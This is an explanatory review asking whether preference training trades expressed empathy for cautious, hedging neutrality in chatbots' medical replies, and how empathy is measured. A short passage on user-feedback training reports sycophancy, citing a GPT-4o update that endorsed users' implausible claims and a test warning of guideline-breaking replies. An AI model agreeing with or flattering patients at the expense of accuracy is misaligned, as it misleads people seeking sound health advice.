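# Does preference training trade expressed empathy for cautious neutrality in medical dialogue?

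## What are expressed empathy, cautious neutrality and preference training?

Many people now ask health questions of chatbots that run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of writing. Nearly half of physicians report that patients consult ChatGPT before a visit, according to *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026). Developers shape how a chatbot answers late in training, through preference training, in which people or other models compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. If these judges favour caution, they may unintentionally teach the model to drop the words that show a patient that someone has understood their distress.

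In an invented example, a 49-year-old man writes: "My heart has been fluttering on and off since Tuesday. My dad died of a heart attack at 52. I can't sleep for thinking about it. Is this my heart?" One possible reply is: "Extra heartbeats often cause brief fluttering like this, and they are usually harmless. Caffeine and lack of sleep can bring them on. See your doctor this week and ask for a heart tracing (ECG). Call an ambulance if you have chest pain, faint or struggle to breathe." Another possible reply is the same except for an added opening sentence: "After losing your father that way, of course a flutter in your chest frightens you and keeps you awake."

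Both replies give the same facts, advice and warning, but only the longer one acknowledges the fear. If judges keep choosing one of them, training makes replies of that kind more likely. They might prefer the shorter one because it sounds more professional. Judges may also ignore the acknowledgement and simply prefer replies with more hedges and more referrals to a doctor. If those replies also tend to be colder, training removes the acknowledgement even though the judges never objected to it.

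### Clinical empathy, and the part of it that a text can show

Mercer and Reynolds (2002), in *Empathy and quality of care*, described clinical empathy as three abilities: to understand the patient's situation, perspective and feelings; to communicate that understanding and check its accuracy; and to act on it with the patient in a helpful way. With the man in the example, a doctor would have to understand that the flutter is so alarming because of his father's death, tell him so in a way that lets him correct any misunderstanding, and arrange the ECG.

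Only the communication part of empathy is visible in a written reply. Understanding happens in the clinician's mind, or in whatever does that job in a model. Helpful action mostly comes later, and both replies give the same advice to prepare for it. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) states that human evaluators rate language models' output as highly empathetic, but that it is unknown whether the models represent the user's emotion internally or only reproduce the surface patterns of empathetic language.

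Expressed empathy is the wording in a reply that recognises, names or responds to the patient's feelings or situation, regardless of what the writer feels. Perceived empathy is how empathetic a reader judges the reply to be. Research on chatbots has relied heavily on readers' judgements, and *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) notes that few studies have looked at the language itself.

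Concentrating on words seems consistent with how patients and clinicians understand empathy. Bennett-Weston and Howick interviewed eight patients and eight practitioners in 2024 for *Patient and Practitioner Perspectives on the Definition and Measurement of Therapeutic Empathy*. Both groups held that a clinician who feels concern must also show it. One patient gave "it sounds like you feel anxious" as an example of a phrase that makes a person feel understood. Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common this view is, but it fits the older definition, in which communicating is a separate component of empathy.

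Ta, Drewery and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 studies of recorded consultations in *Communicating empathy sympathy and compassion in healthcare consultations*. They found that clinicians show empathy by naming emotions, claiming or displaying an understanding of what the patient is going through, and sharing similar experiences of their own. Clinicians also use gestures and short exclamations. Much of this is lost on a screen, and a model has no bereavement of its own to share, so only wording remains. *Unlikely Storyteller*, a study of medical advice written by language models, distinguishes supportive statements, which acknowledge worry and offer reassurance, from validation, which treats the emotion as understandable. The extra sentence in the example offers only validation, while "I'll help you work out what to do next" would offer only support. A coding scheme described in the survey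 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also counts questions that ask to learn more about the person's experience.

Warmth differs from expressed empathy, although many writers use the words interchangeably. Warmth is the friendliness and good intent that a reply conveys, and it can be present without any understanding of the patient. "Great that you asked, we'll get this sorted together" is warm, but it could answer almost any medical question. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) combines the two in its rewriting instructions, which call for empathy specific to the person's situation and acknowledgement of feelings, as well as contractions, an inclusive "we" and the tone of a trusted friend. A model trained on such rewrites becomes both friendlier and more empathetic, so a finding about it may not hold for expressed empathy alone.

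Not every message calls for empathy. An empathic opportunity is a passage in which a patient states an emotion, a difficulty or progress to which a clinician could respond. The man with the flutter offers at least two when he mentions his father's death and his sleeplessness. A question about whether to take a tablet with food usually offers none. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* builds on this idea by labeling the patient's query, before any reply exists, according to whether an emotional reaction or an expression of understanding would be appropriate. A reply that expresses no empathy is therefore a loss only if the message contained an empathic opportunity.

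### Cautious neutrality

Cautious neutrality is the style of a reply that commits itself to little and keeps its distance. Four features commonly go under that heading:

- Hedged claims: "This may be an extra heartbeat."
- Referral to a professional: "Please see your doctor about this."
- Refusal to answer: "I can't advise on heart symptoms."
- Unemotional tone: "Palpitations are common in adults."

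In its full form, cautious neutrality combines hedging, referral and an unemotional tone, with refusal as the extreme case. These features don't always occur together. The two replies to the man with the flutter both hedge ("often", "usually") and refer him to a doctor, but only one is cold. Even a refusal can express empathy, as in "I can't tell from here whether this is your heart, and I know that is the one thing you want to hear tonight." An unemotional tone limits expressed empathy the most but doesn't rule it out. "You are worried because of how your father died" is flat, but it shows that the writer took in what the man said.

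A study that counts hedges therefore does not measure empathy, and a rise in referrals does not prove that a model expresses less empathy. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) varied tone on its own by using system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The prompts ranged from a minimal version, which asked for direct answers without emotional language, to an extreme version, which put emotional connection first. Another version asked for warmth towards emotional content and directness about facts, which is roughly what the longer reply in the example does. This part of the work involved no further training.

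Each feature also has a proper use. Hedging is honest when the diagnosis is uncertain, and a referral is good advice for a man with a new flutter whose father died at 52. Distance has a place too. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) points out that physicians have to balance emotional warmth with clinical detachment to keep their facts precise under time pressure. The people Bennett-Weston and Howick interviewed thought that too much emotion from a clinician could burden the patient, and that in an emergency, action should come before conversation about feelings.

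### How a model learns its manner

A language model usually goes through three stages of training, and each can affect how it addresses a patient.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next piece of a text, using books, websites and many other sources. Afterwards it can continue a passage in the style of a textbook, a hospital leaflet or a patients' forum, but it has no consistent style of its own.

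In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate good replies to example messages. In medical dialogue, SFT mainly teaches the style of the field, common patterns of clinical reasoning and an appropriate tone, according to *PrivMedChat* (2026), which describes a training method for medical chatbots. If the examples are brisk notes from busy doctors, the model learns to be brisk. A model can therefore lose expressed empathy before preference training begins, so researchers who find colder answers after "fine-tuning" need to specify which kind they used.

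Preference training teaches a language model from comparisons between replies. In the older form, which *PrivMedChat* also describes, a separate reward model learns from many pairs to predict which reply a judge would prefer. It then scores new replies, and the language model is trained to produce replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the pairs. Savage (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, explains that SFT only makes good examples more likely, whereas DPO also makes rejected ones less likely. This matters for empathy because the model can learn to avoid a sentence of acknowledgement that keeps appearing in rejected replies.

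Preference training has no built-in direction. Everything depends on who, or what, does the preferring.

Companies often pay raters to compare replies using written guidelines, and these raters may have no medical background. Clinicians can also compare replies, and they know more about what is dangerous to say. Savage used a physician's own decisions for sorting patient messages by urgency and the answer key for examination questions. For summaries of hospital notes, Savage used text by GPT-4 as the preferred version and text by Llama 2, a weaker model, as the rejected one. None of these tasks involved writing to a patient, and Savage did not measure empathy.

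Users also supply preferences, for instance when a developer trains on their thumbs-up clicks, and they may reward agreement. *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a test of how finished models respond to simulated emergency patients, warns that training for user satisfaction can favour replies that break clinical guidelines. It cites OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, after which the model endorsed users' implausible claims. This fault is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. The test did not measure empathy, so it cannot show whether kindness and compliance went together.

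Other models increasingly act as judges because they are cheap and fast, and the model being trained can pick up their preferences. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied DPO to a model that answers questions about images, using a language model's ratings to choose the better replies. Across three sets of test questions, uses of "seems to be" and its variants rose from 100 to 407. Hedging therefore increased after training on a model's preferences, although the study did not use medical images or measure empathy.

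Researchers can also decide in advance which kind of reply training will favor. *Empathy by Design* (2025), a project on conversations with patients and caregivers, used pairs in which the preferred reply was supportive and accessible and the rejected one was prescriptive or overly technical. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) used doctors' original replies as the rejected ones and soothing rewrites of them as the preferred ones. Both projects used DPO to make replies more comforting. Any trade of empathy for neutrality must therefore come from which replies particular judges reward.

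### What clinicians' empathy does for patients

The trade matters more if empathy helps patients. In *Effects of empathic and positive communication in healthcare consultations*, Howick, Moscrop and colleagues (2018) pooled seven randomized trials of empathic consultations and found that they improved pain, anxiety and satisfaction by a standardized mean difference of 0.18 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32). This measure is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of the scores. A value of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.8 as large. On a pain scale from 0 to 10, where the spread is commonly about two points, the improvement is less than half a point.

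The same review found a larger benefit when clinicians encouraged patients to expect improvement, with an effect of 0.43 on psychological outcomes, mostly pain, in 18 trials. No trial in the review tested a chatbot, but a reply that hedges every hopeful statement may lose some of this benefit even if it acknowledges the patient's fear. The 11 trials that looked for adverse effects found no evidence of them.

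The evidence on empathy is limited. The seven trials listed in *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations* covered chronic pain, anxiety, distress in cancer, irritable bowel syndrome and satisfaction after primary care, and their results varied more than chance alone would explain. *Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes* reports that none of them followed patients for longer than three weeks. A newer review, *The effect of practitioner empathy on patient satisfaction* (Keshtkar, Madigan and colleagues, 2024), gathered 14 randomized trials with 1,986 patients. Every trial pointed towards higher satisfaction, but five had a high risk of bias, and the reporting was too poor for a firm overall estimate.

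Observational studies give much larger estimates. *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations* found that patients who gave their doctor a high empathy score had about six times the odds of feeling more able to cope after a telephone call, compared with those who gave a low score. But the same patients rated both the doctor's empathy and their own ability to cope, and a patient who is pleased with the call is likely to rate both higher.

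The largest recent trial found no benefit for patients. Bishop, Becque and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of communication skills e-learning for primary care practitioners*, randomized 53 general practices in England and Wales and followed 1,682 patients for six months. Practitioners in one group took an online course in empathy and realistic optimism, averaging 81 minutes. Eight weeks later, they were more confident than untrained practitioners in their ability to convey empathy. However, their patients reported no less pain and felt no better able to cope. Patients with muscle or joint pain rated the trained practitioners' empathy at 39.2 out of 50 and the untrained practitioners' at 39.6. Because perceived empathy did not rise, the trial does not show whether a real increase would have helped. The gap between practitioners' confidence and patients' scores is consistent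 with other research. *Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes* reports that studies have found no correlation between physicians' ratings of their own empathy and their patients' ratings of it.

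## How is empathy in a medical conversation measured?

In the trial by Bishop and colleagues, whether empathy had risen depended on who was asked. Patients, clinicians or trained coders reading transcripts can rate empathy, and researchers increasingly use software. Most of the instruments predate chatbots, and none of the validation studies described here compared a model before and after preference training. The studies do show what a score means, which researchers need to know to tell whether training has raised or lowered empathy.

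### Patients' ratings

The Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure, which Stewart Mercer and colleagues published in 2004, is a questionnaire that patients fill in after a consultation. They rate the clinician on ten items, each from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Total scores range from 10 to 50, and a patient who answers "very good" to every item gives a score of 40. Patients may skip up to two items, each of which is then scored as the average of the items they answered.

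Some items come close to expressed empathy, such as whether the clinician really listened, fully understood the patient's concerns and showed compassion. Others concern the broader relationship, such as whether the patient felt at ease, could tell their story and was of interest as a whole person. The remaining four cover being positive, explaining clearly, helping the patient to take control and agreeing on a plan. In the wording reproduced by UC San Diego, the item about explanations includes the note "not being vague". A heavily hedged reply could therefore lose points even if it acknowledged the patient's fear. The total would not be enough to tell why, so a study of cautious neutrality would need the scores for each item.

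According to *Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments*, Mercer's group based the CARE items on the literature and in-depth interviews with patients. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* reports that CARE has high acceptability and face validity, meaning that its items look relevant to empathy. Participants in that study used a Swedish translation to rate their interviewer, so people can evidently answer such questions about an automated system. The items are harder to apply to a single written reply, because someone who sends one message and gets one answer can't say much about whether the other side let them tell their story.

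The Jefferson Scale of Patient Perceptions of Physician Empathy (JSPPPE) is shorter. Patients rate their agreement with five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement is that the clinician "can view things from my perspective", and another is about whether the clinician seems to care about the patient and the family. In *Patient Perceptions of Clinician's Empathy*, Hojat, DeSantis and Gonnella (2017) define empathy much as Mercer and Reynolds do, but stress that it mainly involves understanding rather than feeling.

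To validate a scale, researchers check whether its scores correlate with related measures. In *Jefferson Scale of Patient's Perceptions of Physician Empathy*, Kane, Gotto and colleagues compared the scale (JSPPPE) with an established form on which patients rate their doctors' communication and professionalism. Among 225 patients, the correlation was 0.75, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. JSPPPE scores were also higher when patients agreed more strongly that the doctor shows concern for their feelings (0.86), and lower when they agreed more strongly that the doctor is always in a hurry (−0.50).

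In another study, of 535 outpatients, scores on the scale had a correlation of 0.93 with overall satisfaction with the doctor. Hojat and colleagues count this in the scale's favour. But a correlation that high suggests that the five items barely distinguish a doctor who understands the patient from one the patient likes for some other reason. A patient might like a chatbot, for example, because it answers quickly or at length.

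Reliability depends on the setting. Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, indicates how consistently the items of a scale measure the same thing. It exceeded 0.96 among the 535 outpatients, who knew their doctors well, but was only 0.48 and 0.58 in two studies of doctors in training, whom patients had met more briefly. Reading one chatbot reply from a stranger's position is more like those brief meetings. In the study by Kane and colleagues, 78% of the doctors received the highest possible score, so the scale could not register any improvement in them.

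Patients' perceptions of empathy are still worth measuring because, in research cited by Hojat and colleagues, they correlated most strongly with clinical outcomes, followed by observers' ratings and then clinicians' ratings of themselves.

### Clinicians' ratings of themselves

The Jefferson Scale of Empathy is a 20-item questionnaire on which clinicians rate themselves using seven levels of agreement. For *Physician empathy* (2002), 704 physicians in and around Philadelphia completed it. The items cover taking the patient's perspective, compassionate care and standing in the patient's shoes. *To be or not to be empathic* quotes one: "I try to think like my patient in order to render better care." The version for medical students also includes items about their opinions, such as one in *Eleven years of data on the Jefferson Scale of Empathy* on whether understanding patients' emotions is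 an important part of the physician-patient relationship.

A language model can fill in the form, but its answers would reveal little about how it treats patients. The items concern effort and attitude, and when a model writes that it tries to think like its patients, it is unclear whether this reflects anything that happens while it answers them. Preference training also shapes how a model describes itself. If judges rewarded a model for denying that it has feelings, its score on the form would probably fall, even if its replies to patients stayed the same.

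The gap between clinicians' and patients' ratings shows up on this scale too. Hojat and colleagues list four comparisons with the JSPPPE. The correlation was 0.48 among family medicine residents and 0.24 among internal medicine residents, though the latter was not statistically significant. With simulated patients, it was 0.19 among medical students and almost zero among 214 residents.

### Trained coders

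Coders read a transcript and use a manual to mark what the patient revealed and how the clinician responded. They don't consider whether the patient liked the response.

Bylund and Makoul (2002), in *Empathic communication and gender in the physician–patient encounter*, developed the Empathic Communication Coding System (ECCS). Coders begin with the patient's side and mark each empathic opportunity as a statement of emotion, progress or challenge. Rey Velasco, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-narrative review of coding tools for healthcare interactions*, illustrate these with a patient who is scared of surgery, one who has been eating healthily and one who struggles to walk 10,000 steps. The coders then grade the clinician's response:

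- Level 0, denial: the clinician ignores or contradicts what the patient said.
- Level 1, perfunctory recognition: the clinician responds automatically, for instance with "hmm".
- Level 2, implicit recognition: the clinician picks up a side issue and leaves the main one alone.
- Level 3, acknowledgement: the clinician addresses the patient's statement directly.
- Level 4, confirmation: the clinician conveys that the feeling, difficulty or progress is legitimate.
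- Level 5, shared feeling or experience: the clinician claims the same emotion or a similar experience.

Some researchers use a finer version, which splits acknowledgement by whether the clinician pursues the subject, and others use a simpler one. *Examining the role of pre‐visit anxiety on patient uncertainty*, a study of breast cancer consultations, sorted responses into missed, positive and negative, and counted an opportunity as missed if the clinician carried on without explicitly acknowledging the emotion.

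#### Adapting the system to written messages

In *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages*, Shetty (2026) adapted the ECCS to messages that patients send to their clinicians through a health system's website. The messages came from family practices in Pennsylvania between 2018 and 2023. Two coders read 500 of them in batches of 50, settling disagreements and revising the definitions after each batch. They tested their agreement on another 100, then divided a final 500 between them.

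Coding written messages required several changes. The coders dropped perfunctory recognition, which depends on behaviour such as facing away from the patient. They also stopped rating how intense an opportunity was, because they found this too hard to judge from text. They treated capital letters, exclamation marks and "ugh" as signs of anger or frustration. They did not grade notes written only to tell the patient that someone had forwarded the message.

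The raters agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 for finding opportunities and 0.91 for grading responses. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The team had set 0.75 as the minimum.

Of the 1,100 messages, 576 contained an empathic opportunity. Of these, 94% described a challenge and 17% stated an emotion. Searching patients' messages for words such as "afraid" would therefore miss most empathic opportunities.

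Clinicians sent 483 replies to these messages. The coders graded 328 as acknowledgement, 63 as confirmation, one as a shared feeling, 52 as implicit recognition and five as denial. The other 34 were forwarding notes. Shetty counted only confirmation and shared feeling as high empathy, which gives 64 replies, or 13%. Another 130 messages got no direct answer in the same thread. Shetty did not treat silence as denial, because 22 of the 30 such cases the team checked had an explanation, such as the clinician having telephoned the patient or answered in another thread.

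In Shetty's version, a purely clinical answer to a question about a painful cyst counts as acknowledging the patient's difficulty. Such a reply may contain no expressed empathy, and might have counted as a missed opportunity under the breast cancer study's stricter rule. A bare referral gets a lower grade. When a patient described months of increasingly unbearable pain and asked about a scan, the clinician told them to come in for an appointment, which Shetty classed as implicit recognition. The ECCS can therefore detect one typical form of cautious neutrality, which is to refer the patient without responding to what they said.

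The study included only human clinicians, so it provides a baseline for messages of this kind but doesn't measure the effects of training a model.

#### A worked example

The man with the fluttering heart mentions his symptom, his father's death at 52 and his sleepless nights, which are all statements of challenge under the ECCS. Coders might disagree about whether "I can't sleep for thinking about it" is also a statement of emotion, since he doesn't name a feeling.

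Suppose he receives three replies with the same advice: "Brief flutters usually come from extra heartbeats, which are mostly harmless. See your doctor this week for a heart tracing." The neutral reply contains only this advice. The other two begin with an extra sentence, which offers formulaic sympathy in one and acknowledges something specific in the other. The table shows how a coder could grade each reply, first as a whole and then for each opportunity.

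| Opening sentence | Whole reply | Flutter | Father's death | Sleeplessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Acknowledgement | Acknowledgement | Denial (ignored) | Denial (ignored) |
| "I'm sorry to hear that." | Confirmation | Confirmation | Unclear | Unclear |
| "After losing your father that way, of course a flutter in your chest frightens you and keeps you awake." | Confirmation | Confirmation | Confirmation | Confirmation |

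Shetty graded each reply as a whole, according to whether it responded to at least one opportunity, so formulaic sympathy and specific acknowledgement get the same grade. Shetty accepted simple phrases as confirmation because primary care messages are often direct and practical, but noted that mental health care may need a stricter standard. Grading each opportunity separately shows the difference, and would also reveal whether a model had drifted from specific acknowledgement into stock phrases, which would not change the whole-reply grade.

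A one-question star rating, like the one Ayers and colleagues used in 2023 to compare ChatGPT with physicians, gives less detail. Suppose two readers rate the three replies for empathy from one to five stars. The first gives the neutral reply two stars and the others four each, because both sound kind. The second is grateful for a clear answer and gives all three replies four stars. Formulaic sympathy and specific acknowledgement both average four stars, and the neutral reply averages only one star less, although it ignores the father's death. If a newly trained model fell from four stars to three, the rating alone would not show whether it had dropped its sympathy, become too brief or added hedges.

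#### Cues, concerns and the space to say more

The Verona coding definitions of emotional sequences (VR-CoDES) focus more on hints. A concern is an explicit statement of a negative emotion, such as "I am worried about the side effects". A cue only hints at a negative emotion, as in "I have been fired". The man's sleeplessness would probably be a cue. Hints matter because patients often leave their feelings unstated. *A model of empathic communication in the medical interview* lists recognising these feelings and inviting the patient to explore them among the basic skills of empathy.

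Coders record what led up to the cue or concern, including whether the clinician prompted it. They then classify the response by whether it refers to the cue explicitly and whether it gives the patient space to say more. Combining these judgements produces 17 categories. Acknowledging the worry or asking about it provides space, whereas ignoring it, postponing it or changing the subject reduces space. Some categories for giving information or advice also count as reducing space. The neutral reply to the man with the flutter would probably fall into one of these, although Shetty's version of the ECCS counts it as an acknowledgement. "What frightens you most about it?" would count as providing space under VR-CoDES, even though it expresses no sympathy.

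Rey Velasco and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.93 for classifying responses and 0.70 for identifying cues and concerns. As in Shetty's study, coders agreed less on what the patient had revealed than on how the clinician responded. *How are emotional distress and reassurance expressed in medical consultations* applied VR-CoDES to 22 recordings, with kappas between 0.77 and 0.95, and also gave patients the CARE questionnaire, so researchers can compare what a clinician said with how the patient received it. VR-CoDES covers only negative emotions, so a reply that ignores a patient's pride in quitting smoking would not count against the clinician.

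#### Counting everything that anyone says

In the broader Roter Interaction Analysis System (RIAS), coders assign every utterance by the doctor or patient to exactly one category. There are 29 task-focused categories, such as gathering data and counselling, and 14 socioemotional ones for the doctor, including empathy, concern and reassurance. Coders also rate each speaker on six-point scales for qualities such as anxiety, interest and friendliness. They work directly from the recording, which saves transcription time. Researchers have adapted the system to many languages, and its results can predict patient outcomes. Reliability ranges from 0.65 to 0.85.

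If the share of a chatbot's utterances that expressed empathy fell from 2% to 1% after training, RIAS would show the drop. However, it does not analyse which utterance responds to which, so it would not show whether the lost utterances had responded to patients' fears or offered sympathy that nobody needed.

Rey Velasco and colleagues reviewed 11 coding tools, including these three, and knew of no validated method for health conversations in which people exchange messages over a longer period. Shetty's adaptation partly fills that gap. Aster, Ragaller and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Virtual Patient*, also applied the ECCS to written chats, but ChatGPT played the patient and medical students took the history. Two psychologists reached an agreement of 0.77. Of the 93 exchanges with an empathic opportunity, the students ignored it in 34 and recognised it only implicitly in 41. The other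 18 responses reached acknowledgement or higher, as did most of the clinicians' replies in Pennsylvania. The students had less experience, but the two teams may also have distinguished implicit recognition from acknowledgement differently. Percentages from different ECCS studies are only comparable if the coders used the same manual.

### Automated measures

Coding replies by hand is slow, so a developer who wants to compare thousands of them before and after training needs a program to do it. Several kinds are in use.

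EPITOME (Sharma and colleagues, 2020) comes from research on online mental health support. It measures three things in a reply: emotional reactions, such as expressing concern; interpretations, which convey an understanding of what the person is going through; and explorations, which ask about it. Crowdworkers labelled conversations for all three. *Assessing Empathy in Large Language Models with Real-World Physician-Patient Interactions* (Luo, Warren and colleagues, 2024) explains that other researchers later trained a classifier for each and averaged the results.

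The separate EPITOME scores are more informative than the average. "I'm sorry to hear that" is an emotional reaction, while the sentence about the father's death is mainly an interpretation. If a model replaced one with the other, the separate scores would change but the average might not. Luo and colleagues warn that the three categories may not suit every situation, and a message to a clinic differs from a post on a support forum.

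Sentiment classifiers sort text into positive and negative, and emotion classifiers attach labels such as sadness or fear. Their training data can have little to do with medicine. For the EDOS dataset, people labelled the emotions in 9,000 film subtitles, and a classifier trained on those labels then extended the dataset to more than a million entries. A more basic limitation is that these classifiers detect the emotion in a text, whereas empathy is a response to someone else's emotion. A sentiment classifier might well mark the sentence about the man's father as negative, because it mentions loss and fright, and would mark "Great question!" as positive.

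Warmth scores are meant to measure the tone of a text. SocioT Warmth uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to calculate a log ratio that is higher for warmer language. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* used a warmth score to check that its models had become warmer. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* tried SocioT Warmth on a few short replies. A reply that called the situation tough, expressed sorrow and offered to listen scored lowest, at 0.091, while "OK." scored 0.153 and "Just OK." scored 0.187. In such short texts, length may affect the score more than empathy does.

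Model judges are the most flexible option, because researchers can ask a language model which of two replies is more empathetic. Luo and colleagues compared such a judge with three patients who had undergone surgery for prostate cancer. The patients read 70 real messages, each with a physician's reply and one from ChatGPT, which had instructions to be empathetic. At least two of the three patients chose ChatGPT's reply for 73% of the messages. The judge, Meta's open model LLaMA, chose ChatGPT's replies in 79% to 92% of cases, depending on how many examples its instructions contained.

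However, the male patients did not provide a firm standard for checking the judge. They agreed slightly less often than chance would predict (kappa = −0.15), so they must have split two to one on most messages. LLaMA's choices were more lopsided than theirs.

### A test of the automated judges

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* validates its automated judges more thoroughly. The researchers collected everyday problems and factual questions, some of them medical. For each, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic reply and a non-empathetic one with similar length and content, and a smaller model wrote a short neutral reply. Three to five people rated each reply for empathy from 1 to 5, and nobody saw more than one reply to the same question. The researchers then checked how often each automated judge ranked a pair of replies in the same order as the median human ratings.

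The trained classifier in the table is a smaller model that the team built to measure empathy, using about 45,000 texts that people had rated for it.

| Judge | Agreement on all pairs | Empathetic against non-empathetic reply of similar length | Empathetic against short neutral reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 57% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 60% | over 99% |
| Trained classifier | 76% | 61% | 91% |
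| SocioT Warmth | 31% | 51% | 12% |

GPT-4o's overall 78% averages two very different results. It almost always recognised the empathetic reply when the alternative was short and neutral. When the replies had similar length and content, it agreed with people in only 57% of cases, where guessing would give about 50%. Of these cases, it agreed with people on 50% of the everyday problems and 71% of the factual questions.

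The harder comparison is the relevant one for preference training. If training removes one sentence of acknowledgement and leaves the advice alone, the replies before and after will look more like the matched pairs than like a full answer and a curt one. A model judge could miss that change, or score replies as more empathetic when they had only become longer.

SocioT Warmth did worse than random guessing, giving the short neutral reply the higher warmth score in most pairs. This fits its high score for "OK." The score might fall if training made a model's replies both longer and more empathetic.

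Several features of the test probably made agreement harder. The researchers weakened stock apologies and reassurances in the replies, which removed clues that a judge could use in ordinary text. Different people rated the two replies in a pair, so some of the human orderings may be unreliable, and no judge could match those consistently. The differences were also slight. For example, one user had packed all the cutlery and had nothing to eat a takeaway with, and the non-empathetic reply began "These things happen to everyone", which some readers would find comforting. GPT-4o was also judging replies it had written. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are now old models, and current ones may detect finer differences.

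### What each measure can detect

A model that stops responding to patients' fears misses empathic opportunities. Coders using the ECCS or VR-CoDES can detect this directly because they first identify the opportunities in the patient's message. Patients' and readers' ratings may also fall, but they may not if people like the brisker style. A program that analyzes only the reply cannot detect missed opportunities because it has no information about whether the patient's message contained any.

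A reply can acknowledge everything a patient said in a tone the patient dislikes. An ECCS coder would give a high grade to "Your anxiety about your father's death is a normal response," but a frightened patient might find it cold. The CARE and JSPPPE questionnaires can detect that reaction if respondents are patients or put themselves in the patient's position, but they don't identify which sentence caused it.

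Changes in vocabulary are the easiest to detect at scale. Sentiment classifiers and warmth scores can process every reply a model produces, and human coders can do similar work on smaller samples using RIAS. These methods would detect a model writing "I'm so sorry you're going through this" more often, but they would count the phrase equally if the patient had only asked whether to take a tablet with food.

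## Do chatbots or physicians write more empathetic replies?

Researchers have usually compared chatbots with physicians by asking readers to rate finished replies, so the results mostly concern perceived empathy. They also tested the models as companies released them, without comparing versions from before and after a particular kind of training.

### The AskDocs comparison

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) used 195 questions drawn at random from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified medical credentials answer health questions. Each question already had an answer from a physician. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT in a new session in December 2022, when it ran on GPT-3.5.

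Three health professionals judged every pair of replies without knowing who had written them. They rated quality and "the empathy or bedside manner provided" on scales from 1 to 5. For empathy, the chatbot's replies averaged 3.65 and the physicians' 2.15. The judges gave an average empathy rating of 4 ("empathetic") or higher to 45.1% of the chatbot's replies and 4.6% of the physicians'.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but later studies share many of this study's weaknesses. Nobody had validated its rating scale, and the raters were co-authors of the paper. ChatGPT's replies also averaged 211 words, compared with 52 for the physicians', and Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have mistaken length for empathy.

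To check whether length explained these results, the researchers looked only at evaluations in which the physician's reply was among the longest quarter. Raters preferred the chatbot's reply in 62% of these, down from 79% overall, and still scored it higher for empathy. However, the check reduced the difference in length without removing it, because a physician's reply needed only about 62 words to fall in that quarter, while three-quarters of the chatbot's replies had at least 168.

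The published examples also suggest that the ratings follow expressed empathy only loosely. The physician told someone who had splashed bleach in an eye "Sounds like you will be fine" and advised rinsing, which earned 2.33 for empathy. ChatGPT's reply, which began by saying it was sorry to hear about the accident, earned 4.67. Replies made up of caution and referral scored both high and low. ChatGPT earned the same 4.67 for a reply about a head injury that gave warning signs, advised rest and recommended getting checked, but expressed no sympathy. A similar reply to someone with pain and bleeding near the tailbone, which listed possible causes and urged a visit to a doctor, earned 2.00.

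### What the pooled studies found

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024, including the one on AskDocs. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher on empathy than the human professionals. The reviewers could pool data from a slightly different set of 13 studies, which gave a standardized mean difference of 0.87 in favour of ChatGPT (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). That is roughly two points on a ten-point scale. If a reader compared one ChatGPT reply with one from a professional, the ChatGPT reply would have a 73% chance of seeming more empathetic.

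The average of 0.87 combines very different results, from 2.08 in favour of ChatGPT for replies to patients' complaints to 0.99 in favour of dermatologists. Chance explains almost none of this variation, so the average is a poor guide to the difference at any particular clinic or website.

Some of the more realistic studies found smaller differences. Only one of the 15 used a validated instrument, the CARE questionnaire. In that study, people with multiple sclerosis rated ChatGPT's answers 1.38 points higher than neurologists' on a scale from 10 to 50, a standardized difference of 0.15. Only two studies used replies that clinicians had written to their own patients with the medical records at hand. One, on messages to internal medicine clinics, found a difference of 0.48 in favour of ChatGPT. The other was the study that favoured the dermatologists. Most of the rest looked at one-off exchanges,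 often on public forums.

Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be moderate in nine studies and serious in six. The reasons included questions hand-picked by researchers and the use of forums, where people may write because they can't get timely care. In all 15 studies, the raters were clinicians, students, lay readers or other patients, not the patients who had asked the questions.

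A newer review adds little independent evidence. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, pooled four studies and reported a difference of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60). At least three of the four were also in the earlier pool, and the team did not use a standard tool to assess bias.

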